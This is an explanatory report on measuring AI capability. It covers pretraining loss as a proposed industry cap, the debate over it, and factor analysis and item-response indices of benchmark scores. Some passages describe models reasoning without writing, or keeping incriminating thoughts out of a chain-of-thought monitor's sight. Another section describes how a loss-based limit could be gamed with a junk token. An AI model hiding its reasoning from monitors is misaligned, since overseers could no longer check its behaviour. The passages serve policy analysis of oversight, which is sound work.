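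The weights are different too. Legg and Hutter weighted environments by simplicity, whereas the loss formula counts every token in the test text equally. The weight a skill gets therefore depends on the choice of text, and rare skills get very little. Suppose a test text has a million tokens, and a hundred of them are predictable only to someone who knows how to carry out a particular cyberattack. If a new model has learned the technique and its loss on each of those tokens is 3 nats lower, its average loss falls by only 0.0003. The loss of OpenAI's models has recently been falling by about 0.156 a year, so ordinary progress produces a change of that size every 17 hours.

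### Loss and benchmark scores

The standard evidence that loss tracks ability comes from Huang, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*. They tested about 30 openly available base models, which had been pretrained on text but not trained further, on 12 benchmarks covering knowledge and common sense, coding, and mathematics. For each area, they also measured how many bits per character each model needed to encode recent text of a matching kind (web pages, code, mathematics papers). In each area, average benchmark scores fell almost linearly as bits per character rose, with a correlation close to −0.95.

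The correlation is impressive, but all the models were base models. Developers now follow pretraining with large-scale reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well, such as correct solutions to science problems. The study could not show what happens to the correlation when companies put very different amounts of effort into that stage. A straight line on a graph of test percentages also doesn't make loss a linear scale of ability. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares loss with human reaction time, which is related to intelligence but not in proportion to it. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 need not matter as much as an equal drop from a higher loss.

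The choice of text also needs checking. Smith, Richardson, Dodge and colleagues (2023) built Paloma, a benchmark that measures loss separately on 546 domains of English and code, because developers had been reporting a single figure and assuming it applied to other kinds of text. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov, 2026) measured the loss of open models on web text, code and miscellaneous data. The three results correlated strongly, although correlations between individual datasets were sometimes weaker. One good, broad mixture of text may therefore be enough to rank models overall, but a question about a particular field, such as virology, calls for text from that field.

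### OpenAI's figures and the proposed limits

OpenAI has tracked perplexity privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Since GPT-3.5, it has measured perplexity on a sample of internal code kept out of the training data. Pachocki published the results in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), acknowledging that they show competitors where OpenAI stands. The right-hand column converts the results to perplexity, assuming they were reported in natural logarithms.

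| | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 |
| Model that began producing major new mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 |

Pachocki thinks developers' many techniques mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large body of data. If so, surprising new abilities should arrive mainly when compression improves, and a limit on loss would apply to them whether or not anyone had thought to test for them. Dangerous-capability evaluations can't do this, because each one starts from a threat somebody has already imagined. Pachocki doesn't know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.70, and says companies may not be testing for it today. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that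 Pachocki thinks another avalanche of pretraining advances could come as soon as 2027.

The proposal is for "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Companies would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. Pachocki's example is a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), an OpenAI study that Pachocki co-wrote, gives a reason to tie loss to this safeguard. It found that models with lower base perplexity are better at reasoning without writing anything down, which leaves a monitor less to read.

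Pachocki concedes four weaknesses in using loss as a measure, which *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists and answers. Companies' loss figures are hard to compare. Loss is also detached from evaluations anyone can act on. For example, nobody can tell from a loss of 0.70 whether to install biology filters or tighten network security. Loss leaves out progress made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go.

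The unknown floor matters because only the loss above it reflects what a model has yet to learn. The floor exists because some of any text is unpredictable even in principle, such as a programmer's arbitrary choice of a variable name. If the floor for OpenAI's code were 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the excess and leave room for only one more step of that size. If it were 0.20, the same step would remove a seventh of the excess and leave room for six more.

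Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, are not much troubled by the floor or the detachment from evaluations. They regard both as problems of when to apply a limit, and they think the case for slowing down is already clear. That reply works for people who share their view of the risks, but it doesn't help a company or regulator decide where to set the limit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale (quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). Pachocki extrapolated his range from the abilities that appeared on the way down to 0.76.

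### The acceleration in 2026

OpenAI's loss has not fallen steadily. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier, and that the fall resumed with GPT-5.3. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the 13 models, leaving out an unreleased internal one. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The ratio is uncertain with so few points, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted.

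The difference between the two rates matters to anyone setting a threshold. OpenAI would go from 0.76 to the 0.68–0.70 range in about five or six months at the newer rate, but in roughly three years at the older one.

Don't Worry About the Vase interprets the break as a sign that AI progress itself is speeding up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues for a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that arrived around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The next big improvement came five or six months later, long enough for another large training run, which by outside estimates takes three or four months. On this account, the curve is steep because a backlog is clearing, and the steep part should end once the backlog is gone. gw does not claim that this is definitely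 true, only that other explanations have to beat it. The loss figures don't rule it out, and results from a few more models would help to decide the matter.

The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape could be an artefact of measurement. The test text is code, and recent models have trained on more code, so their loss might have fallen faster on it than on other text. Ivanov's data are some evidence against this, since the choice between code and other text made little difference, but they cover only open models. Don't Worry About the Vase also doubts Ord's explanation, but notes that OpenAI admits it has only a small amount of held-out data. Anthropic has since published its own curve. According to Techkoll, METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly, perhaps because it had never flattened beforehand.

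A sudden improvement in general ability should show up in other general measures. It does not appear in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks, or in METR's own index. In a research note of 5 December, which Techkoll summarises, METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich offer a possible reason. Models differ in how well they predict each token and in how much they gain from producing more tokens, such as by reasoning longer. Both raise benchmark scores, but only better prediction lowers the loss. The balance between the two may have shifted over time in OpenAI's models. If so, an index that doesn't limit how much models write could rise steadily while the loss stayed flat and then dropped.

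The history of the ECI fits this explanation. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* observes that the index began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, around the time that reasoning models appeared, and that OpenAI's models were responsible. OpenAI's loss barely moved in that period, so a cap on loss would not have reacted. In 2026, loss began to fall faster while the index did not speed up, so a cap on the index would not have reacted to that change. METR presents its explanation as a hypothesis, in a format that gets less review than its reports, but the mismatch between loss and the index is a fact about the data.

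### Tokens, bytes and comparisons between companies

The loss formula divides by the number of tokens, and companies cut text into tokens differently. If two models each predict a text of 1,000 bytes (about 1,000 characters of English) with a total loss of 300 nats, they would compress it equally well, into files of the same length.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss | 300 nats | 300 nats |
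| Number of tokens | 250 | 400 |
| Loss per token | 1.20 nats | 0.75 nats |
| Loss per byte | 0.43 bits | 0.43 bits |

Model B uses shorter tokens, which are individually easier to guess, so its loss per token is lower. Under a cap of 0.76 per token, B would already be over the limit while A looked several generations behind. The remedy is to divide the total by a quantity that doesn't depend on the tokenizer (the program that cuts up the text):

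bits per byte = total loss in nats ÷ (0.693 × number of bytes).

This problem came up on the day that OpenAI published its proposal. Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, wrote that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would put Anthropic's models much closer to any fixed limit. People at OpenAI quickly replied that they were not making a specific proposal and that the adjustment was easy. The adjustment is easy, as the formula shows, but Manheim's complaint was that rivals should not have to explain why a supposedly common rule needs adjusting before it treats them fairly.

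The same issue could affect OpenAI's own history. The company moved to a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase warns that the published curve may not correct for this. A larger vocabulary usually produces fewer, longer tokens, each harder to predict. If the switch reduced the token count of the test code by 5%, a true improvement from 0.91 to 0.86 would appear as one from 0.91 to 0.905, hiding about two years of progress at the old rate. The 2024 switch might explain some of the flat stretch, but it cannot explain a steep fall in 2026.

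Dividing by bytes does not correct for differences in the text itself. OpenAI and Anthropic each test on their own code, and one company's code may be more repetitive than the other's. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports that Anthropic considers only the slopes of the two curves comparable, not their levels. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily assemble a shared dataset. The third party would have to keep the text secret from the companies and would need access to each raw pretrained model, since the model customers use has had further training that changes its probabilities.

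### What a cap on pretraining leaves untouched

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, answered Pachocki on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but argues that it makes a poor basis for a limit. The main reason is reinforcement learning, which has brought large gains in capability with almost no change in loss. oaoage reproduces some of Kaplan's figures, with capability on Anthropic's internal index:

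| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A cap at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses, but their index scores were 130, 133 and 140. These comparisons undermine Huang and colleagues' straight line as a guide to finished models, because the models rank differently by loss than by capability.

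Ivanov tried to estimate how much progress a cap would still allow. The analysis covers 19 open-weight reasoning models (models whose parameters anyone can download) from January 2025 to July 2026. It predicts each model's ECI score from its release date and its base model's loss, adjusted for the tokenizer. Together, these two factors account for 90% of the variation in scores. At equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0), compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. The ratio of these rates suggests that about 52% of progress would continue under a cap.

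Ivanov concludes that a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, and even that may overstate the effect. The figures come from a period when companies were free to improve both stages of training. Under a cap, they would move money and researchers from pretraining to the later stage, which would probably then improve faster. Ivanov also acknowledges that a pattern among open models may not hold for the frontier companies.

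Kaplan objects that a cap on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, and The Rupture Brief quotes the warning that this "may be a more dangerous path". *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* gives this worry some support. It found that reinforcement learning can make models better at controlling what appears in their written reasoning, and a model that can do this could keep incriminating thoughts out of a monitor's sight. The same study is also part of Pachocki's case for a cap, because lower loss improves unwritten reasoning. Both ways of making models more capable weaken monitoring, so a rule that limits only one of them could leave oversight worse off than its supporters expect.

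Larsen and colleagues accept most of this. They find it plausible that existing base models are already good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build still smarter systems despite the cap. But they see this as a reason to add further limits, which they think would be easier to obtain once a first standard was agreed. Pachocki's wording, "perplexity and other measurements", allows for such limits. Their reply is weaker the longer those limits take to add, because if companies had agreed only on a loss cap, the incentive Kaplan describes would operate from the first day.

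Kaplan's alternative is to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic says it will share data with OpenAI and others. Kaplan also raises the idea of outside evaluators working inside the companies, which The Rupture Brief did not find in OpenAI's essay. Using several measures would catch the gains from reinforcement learning that loss misses, but they would lack much of what made loss attractive, because an overall capability score depends on the choice of benchmarks, and AI's effect on the pace of research is much harder to measure than the probability of the next token.

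### Raising the loss on purpose

A company under a cap has a reason to make its model's loss look high. Larsen and colleagues give an extreme example. A model could surely be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. If it gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, the first Z in the test text adds −ln 0, which is infinite, to its loss, and the model stays within any cap. This would be easy to notice, but Larsen and colleagues expect subtler versions to exist.

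A developer could easily build a model whose loss understates its capability. For example, the model could always put 10% of its probability on a junk token that never occurs in real text. This would multiply the probability of every genuine token by 0.9 and raise the loss by −ln 0.9, or 0.105 nats per token. A model with a true loss of 0.70 would score about 0.81, which would hide eight months of progress at OpenAI's recent rate of improvement. Whoever runs the model could recover the original predictions by ignoring the junk token and rescaling the other probabilities.

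A more useful model can also have a worse loss even when nobody is cheating, because loss depends on confidence as well as accuracy. Suppose two models answer questions with two possible answers. The first is right 80% of the time and always gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.80, so its average loss is 0.50 nats. The second is right 85% of the time but always gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.99. Its loss on each wrong answer is 4.6 nats, which brings its average to 0.70. It would need to be right about 89% of the time to match the first model's loss. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) derives the general rule that a more confident model achieves a better perplexity only if its accuracy rises enough to match its confidence.

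The same paper proves that if a model predicts some sequence accurately and confidently, as any model that generalises well does, there must be another sequence that it predicts wrongly despite very low perplexity. This can happen because perplexity is based on the average loss per token. In a sequence of 1,000 tokens, one error with a loss of 5 nats gives an average loss of just 0.005 if every other token is predicted perfectly. If the wrong token is a digit in a dosage or an address in attack code, the whole output may be useless. A low loss can therefore overstate what a model can do, as well as understate it.

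Auditors could catch deliberate manipulation by reading the training code and datasets and by giving the model some extra training to bring out abilities that the company has hidden, as Larsen and colleagues suggest. In the junk-token case, a few minutes of such training would probably be enough. Other cases are ambiguous. A company might switch from predicting the next token to predicting several at once, change its tokenizer in odd ways, or add data that makes the loss worse in a way that is hard to undo. It could have a good technical reason for any of these changes, and auditors would have to decide whether the reason was genuine.

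In a comment on Manheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman, another writer on AI policy, argued that it must be easy to raise perplexity while barely reducing the abilities a company cares about. Manheim replied that most other plausible metrics are even easier to game, but agreed that it would be simple to deliberately worsen a model's loss on a known dataset. Keeping the test text secret is therefore very important, but each company currently holds its own test text and does its own measuring, so a cap would rely on companies acting in good faith.

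Even if companies follow the cap honestly, it has a drawback that grows over time. It limits the models that companies train, but researchers can keep discovering better training methods without using them. Larsen and colleagues call this accumulated, unused progress an overhang. If someone steals the methods, or a company abandons the agreement, capabilities could jump quickly to nearly where they would have been without the cap. They argue that almost every way of slowing AI down creates some overhang, and that the delay is still worthwhile unless faster progress later does more harm than the extra time does good. They support the proposal on balance, provided that a reasonable third party adjudicates it. They would support it much more strongly if it also restricted research on pretraining methods. Enforcing that restriction would require inspecting the research itself, because a method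 that nobody has yet used to train a model has no effect on any measured loss.

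## The general factor in benchmark scores

Kaplan's main objection to a cap on loss was that reinforcement learning makes models far more capable while barely changing the loss. Benchmark scores reflect those gains because the scores come from finished models. But developers report results on dozens of benchmarks, and combining them into one number requires weights. Factor analysis, a method that psychologists developed for intelligence tests, derives the weights from the correlations between scores.

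In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even seemingly unrelated ones. He attributed this to a single hidden quantity, general intelligence, or g. The observation has held up. According to *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024), scores on a wide range of tests correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average, and a general factor accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation between people. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), g scores from separately designed sets of tests correlate above 0.95. Psychologists still dispute whether g is a real thing in the mind or only a summary of the correlations.

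### From correlations to a factor

The analysis starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Benchmarks use different scales, so the analyst rescales every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then calculates the correlation between each pair of columns. These correlations would all be close to zero if each benchmark measured an unrelated ability, which *AI Cartography* (2026) calls the naive assumption of many leaderboards.

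Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. Suppose that three benchmarks, in mathematics, coding and biology, all correlate with one another at 0.8. Because the correlations are equal, the weights are equal too, and the variance of the sum is 1 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.6. Each standardized column has a variance of 1, so this first component accounts for 2.6/3, or 87%, of the total variance.

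In general, if p benchmarks all correlate at r, the first component's share is

(1 + (p − 1) × r) / p.

The first principal component of three uncorrelated benchmarks would still explain a third of the variance in their scores. A high percentage from a handful of benchmarks is therefore weaker evidence of a general factor than it seems. If every pair of benchmarks has a correlation of 0.8, the first component explains 87% of the variance with three benchmarks and 82% with ten.

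Factor analysis makes a slightly different assumption, that each score is the sum of a general part and a part specific to the benchmark:

score = loading × factor + remainder.

With a single factor, the loading is the correlation between the benchmark and the factor, and its square is the share of the benchmark's variance that the factor explains. A loading of 0.8 explains 64% and leaves 36%, which may reflect a special skill, an odd answer format or plain noise. The correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings, so in the three-benchmark example each loading would be √0.8, or about 0.89, and the factor would explain 80% of the variance. Principal components gave 87% for the same data because that method has no separate term for variation specific to one benchmark, as Kearns (2025) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, and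 some of that variation ends up in the component.

The analyst also has to decide how many factors to keep. A common check, parallel analysis, keeps only the components that are larger than those from random tables of the same size. These tables can be made by shuffling each column of the real table, which destroys any relation between benchmarks.

### One factor or several

The earliest factor analysis of language models found more than one factor. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, and three factors, which they labelled comprehension, reasoning and language modelling, together explained 82% of the variance.

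The tasks behind the language-modelling factor mostly measured how well a model predicts text, so this factor is close to prediction loss. Its correlation with reasoning was only 0.22, which could be due to chance. Models that had undergone instruction tuning, which is extra training to follow requests, tended to score higher on reasoning and lower on language modelling. So even in models released by early 2023, training after the initial phase was weakening the link between prediction and useful ability. But 29 models are very few for 27 tasks, and the three-factor model fitted the data poorly, scoring 0.70 on a fit index where researchers usually want at least 0.90.

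Ilić and Gignac used a far larger sample, starting with 3,862 models on a public leaderboard. They removed apparent near copies and analysed the remaining 591 on 12 tests. Every correlation between tests was positive, with an average of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance. A set of mathematics questions had the highest loading, 0.96. They had expected the structure familiar from human testing, in which a general factor sits above separate abilities such as reasoning, mathematical knowledge and reading. However, a statistical model with that structure failed because it implied negative variances. A single factor alone also fitted badly. They got an acceptable fit from a general factor plus a smaller one for knowledge and reading, after adjusting for three pairs of very similar tests.

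Newer studies have similar results. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks and found that one factor explained 75% of the variance. All the loadings were above 0.76, though a loading of 0.76 leaves 42% of a benchmark's variance unexplained. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports that one factor explained almost 70% of the variance in another dataset, where up to three components passed parallel analysis. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, and correlations were nearly as high between benchmarks in different subjects as between those in the same subject.

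One dimension dominates in all the larger studies, but their results differ on what other dimensions exist. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts to unmet preconditions, one of which is having a set of tests broad enough to cover the relevant abilities. Psychologists needed decades to assemble such a set for people, and AI may need a different one.

### How the choice of tests shapes the factor

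Ilić and Gignac used many tests, but they covered a narrow range. All were verbal, and most came from a single large multiple-choice exam, MMLU. Scores on its European and US history sections correlated at 0.97. Several versions of nearly the same test will produce a strong common factor in any population. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that this may have inflated their percentage, so they did not call the factor general intelligence.

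Even a narrow set of tests can produce a strong factor of its own. *AGC-Bench* (2026) covers six domains of creativity, and a single factor accounts for 81.5% of the variance in 83 models' scores. The figure is still 76.8% after controlling for fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. A high percentage therefore shows that scores on the chosen tests are correlated, but not that the tests cover everything a model can do.

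Adding a single benchmark can change how much variance the first component explains. In Krakauer's data, it explains 90% of the variance across five benchmarks, but 62% when MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, is added. MMLU-Pro had almost no correlation (0.04) with HumanEval, a coding benchmark. However, only nine models had scores on all six benchmarks, compared with 19 on the original five, so the change in sample may account for some of the drop.

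Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models a version of Raven's matrices, which psychologists regard as a standard test of fluid reasoning. The test-taker works out the missing picture in a grid of patterns. The models' scores correlated at just 0.09 with their average on 11 ordinary benchmarks. Ten models are too few to estimate a correlation precisely, but the result suggests that the benchmarks don't measure some abilities psychologists consider central, and they could miss dangerous abilities too.

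Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what remains in a broader collection of benchmark scores after removing the main component. That component explained only about half the variance, and a much smaller second one was borderline significant. Models scored high on the second component if they did well at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer or doing office work, and relatively badly at understanding video and solving very hard mathematics problems. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude from 2024 and 2025, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI thinks the pattern reflects what Anthropic chose to work on.

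The component is weak, but it involves skills that matter for safety. A model that can operate a computer without help is more useful to an attacker than one that can only answer questions about computers. A single general score would hide that difference if the second model made up for it in mathematics.

### Why scores rise together

Benchmark scores could correlate simply because models improve over time. Recent models do better than early ones on almost everything, so any two benchmarks will correlate if the sample spans enough years. Krakauer's data cover 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, though more than half the cells in the table are empty. All 28 pairs among the eight best-covered benchmarks correlate positively. On the five core benchmarks, release date alone accounts for between 47% and 72% of the variation in each score. When Krakauer subtracted the time trend, the general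 factor weakened but remained, with the average correlation falling from 0.82 to 0.71 and the first component's share from 90% to 77%.

Krakauer also divided the models into periods and calculated the first component's share in each, using four benchmarks of knowledge, arithmetic, mathematics and coding.

| Period | Models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
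| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer interprets this as a rise and fall. During the peak, companies all followed the same recipe of larger models and more data, so their models improved at everything together. Companies then began to specialise, building models for long reasoning, coding or tool use. The last row is based on four models, too few for any significance test. The fall from 92% to 80% is better supported, because the five core benchmarks show a similar fall (92% to 77%), with seven models in each period.

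Even this fall may be due to higher scores, which rose from an average of 59% to 80% between the two periods. As models approach the top of a benchmark, the real differences between them shrink, and chance accounts for more of the differences that remain. This would lower the correlations even if no company had specialised. Krakauer's permutation tests confirm a general factor in both periods, and no second factor passes them, but they do not test whether the general factor became weaker.

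As further evidence of specialisation, Krakauer reports that after subtracting the general component from the five core benchmarks, seven of the ten remaining correlations are negative, with an average of −0.24. The subtraction would produce about that average anyway, so the average does not by itself support Krakauer's conclusion that models gain one kind of skill at the expense of another. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the component, so each model's five leftover scores add up to roughly zero. A model that scores higher than the component predicts on one benchmark must score lower than predicted on others, and if the leftover scores are equally variable, their average correlation has to be about −1/4. The pairs that stay positive are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlates positively with graduate-level science questions, and school arithmetic with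 coding.

Model size is another possible explanation for the general factor. Kearns analysed 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning and language puzzles. One factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared, and models with more parameters scored higher on it. Kearns argues that this factor is a proxy for size. When Kearns included size in the analysis and also rescaled the scores to magnify differences near guessing level and near perfection, the dominant factor split into three, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%.

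But this does not show that size was responsible, because Kearns also ran a version with the rescaled scores and no information about size, and it split in almost exactly the same way, into 41%, 37% and 14%. The rescaling seems to have broken up the factor. A more direct check, subtracting from each score what a model's size would predict, reduced the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. Size therefore explains some of the common variation but leaves much of it unexplained. Ilić and Gignac likewise found that the number of parameters accounts for about a quarter of the variation in their general factor. A better measure of scale that included training data might account for more.

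The models in these studies are also not a random sample. Kearns notes that companies may release only the models that do well in internal tests. Krakauer points out that companies train on overlapping text from the internet and tune their models for well-known benchmarks. Many open models are modified copies of a few originals. Ilić and Gignac tried to account for the copies by repeating their analysis on samples of 2,415, 1,599 and 591 models, and got similar results each time. But for the smaller samples they identified copies mainly by name and parameter count, so models with different names but a common ancestor could have remained.

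Epoch AI describes two worlds that could produce the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can only raise or lower that ability. In the "contingent" world, many separate abilities each take their own work to improve, and developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Epoch AI regards the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's investment in agentic coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

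The difference matters to anyone who wants to use a general score as a warning. In the deep world, progress on harmless benchmarks brings dangerous skills with it. In the contingent world, a company's models could improve on the general score for years without getting better at virology, or get much better at virology while the score hardly moved. Real models probably lie somewhere in between, and correlations between benchmarks can't show where.

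### From many models to one

Correlations between benchmark scores alone do not show that the general factor is a part of each model that drives all its scores. The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued against Spearman in 1916 that tests may correlate without any general ability, simply because they draw on overlapping sets of small abilities.

Suppose models differ in 100 small, independent skills, and each benchmark draws equally on 80 of them, picked at random. Any two benchmarks will then share about 64 skills, and their scores will correlate at 64/80, or 0.8. With three such benchmarks, the first component will explain 87% of the variance, as in the earlier example. An analyst would find a strong general factor even though no model has a general ability.

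Even if the factor has a single cause, a model's score on it is a weighted average of its benchmark scores, which can hide a dangerous strength. With three equally weighted benchmarks, a model one standard deviation above average in each of mathematics, coding and biology gets the same factor score as a model that is average in mathematics and coding but three standard deviations above average in biology.

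Factor analysis also detects only differences between models. If every model in the sample has a skill, or none does, scores on it don't vary and cannot correlate with anything. The loading of a dangerous ability that no model has yet acquired therefore remains unknown until some models have the ability and others don't.

A correlation across models also doesn't show what will happen when a developer changes one of them. Scores in mathematics and coding may rise together across the industry because companies work on both, even if extra training in coding doesn't improve a given model's mathematics. Training SeqCoder on artificial sequences, for instance, didn't improve its performance on natural data. Kearns raises the same reservation about the thesis's own results, which come from observing models and so can't establish that an underlying capability causes the scores.

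### Human tests and the case for prediction

Some critics object to looking for a general factor in benchmark scores because the concept comes from human psychology. In *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Reddy (2025) calls the general factor in language models an illusion. Reddy argues that g in people reflects shared neural resources, genetic influences and processing efficiency. In a language model, the same statistical pattern could come from correlations in the training data, the constraints of the architecture, sensitivity to the wording of prompts or how the model divides up text. Reddy asserts, but does not demonstrate, that the human and artificial factors have no causes in common.

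Haznitrama and colleagues provide better evidence that the analogy is weak. They compared which versions of two cognitive tests were hard for people and which were hard for models. For two of the ten models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the results matched people's about as well as people's matched each other's. For the other eight, agreement was close to zero or negative. In one test, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid looking in the same place twice. The human participants, only 11 of them, made most of their mistakes by forgetting where they had looked, and scored almost perfectly when they could see a record of their moves. The models always had this record, yet several scored near zero on the harder picture version.

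A label for a human ability, such as "reasoning", may therefore be misleading when applied to a factor in models. Ilić and Gignac left open whether their factor reflects intelligence, meaning the ability to solve new problems, or achievement, meaning having learned the material. That distinction matters less to evaluators of misuse than to psychologists, since a learned recipe can help an attacker as much as an original one.

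The best reply to the objection is that prediction does not depend on the analogy. If models that do well on ten benchmarks also tend to do well on an eleventh, the ten scores help predict the eleventh, whatever the reason. Kearns tested this by leaving out each of the 19 tasks in turn and using factors from the other 18 to predict how the best models would do on it. The average squared error was about a third of the error from predicting by model size alone, but it ranged from 0.08 for questions about a table of penguins to 5.88 for working out when someone was free during the day.

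Even when a test loads strongly on the general factor, predictions for a single model can be far off. Suppose a test of some dangerous skill has a loading of 0.8, and a new model is two standard deviations above average on the general factor. The best guess for its test score is 0.8 × 2, or 1.6 standard deviations above average. The unexplained 36% of the variance corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.6, so if the errors follow a normal curve, a 95% range for the score runs from about 0.4 to 2.8. The model could be only slightly better than average at the dangerous skill or among the best ever tested. This range also assumes that the new model comes from the same population as the old ones, which stops being true when a developer trains it in a new way or concentrates on one skill.

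## Capability indices built from many benchmarks

Factor analysis needs scores for most models on most benchmarks, but most of those scores are missing. Developers stop running old benchmarks once their models get nearly everything right, and early models score zero on the hard new ones, so the weakest and strongest models often have no informative benchmark in common. Schools have the same problem when pupils sit different exams. Item response theory, a branch of educational statistics, addresses it by estimating the pupils' ability and the questions' difficulty together, on one scale, so that a good mark on a hard exam counts for more than the same mark on an easy one. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the idea to AI, treating models as the pupils and whole benchmarks as the questions.

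### The curve behind the index

The index assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows

score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly scores change around that point. Epoch AI illustrates this with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, which both have a difficulty of 145.4.

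| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI separates models more sharply when their capability is near its difficulty, but outside that narrow range, very different models get similar scores.

A program finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the recorded scores. The scores don't determine the scale's zero point or unit, because the predictions stay the same if you add 10 to every capability and difficulty, or if you double them all and halve the slopes. Epoch AI therefore sets the scale by convention, placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-5's score is about 15% higher, but that doesn't mean it is 15% more capable, just as a person with an IQ of 115 is not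 15% cleverer than average.

The current version of the fit is Bayesian, so it produces a range of plausible values for each model. Epoch AI publishes the average with a 90% interval. The two anchor models have no interval because their scores are fixed at 130 and 150, so every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. The index includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores lie between 10% and 90%, where scores are most informative. In June 2026 the index used 41 benchmarks.

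### Comparing models that share no test

A small example shows how the method links models. Suppose two tests both have a slope of 1, and three models have these scores:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 88% | 50% |
| Model B | 50% | not taken |
| Model C | not taken | 27% |

Inverting the logistic curve gives C − D = ln(score/(1 − score)). C is therefore about 2 units above D when a model scores 88% on a test, equal to D at 50%, and about 1 unit below D at 27%.

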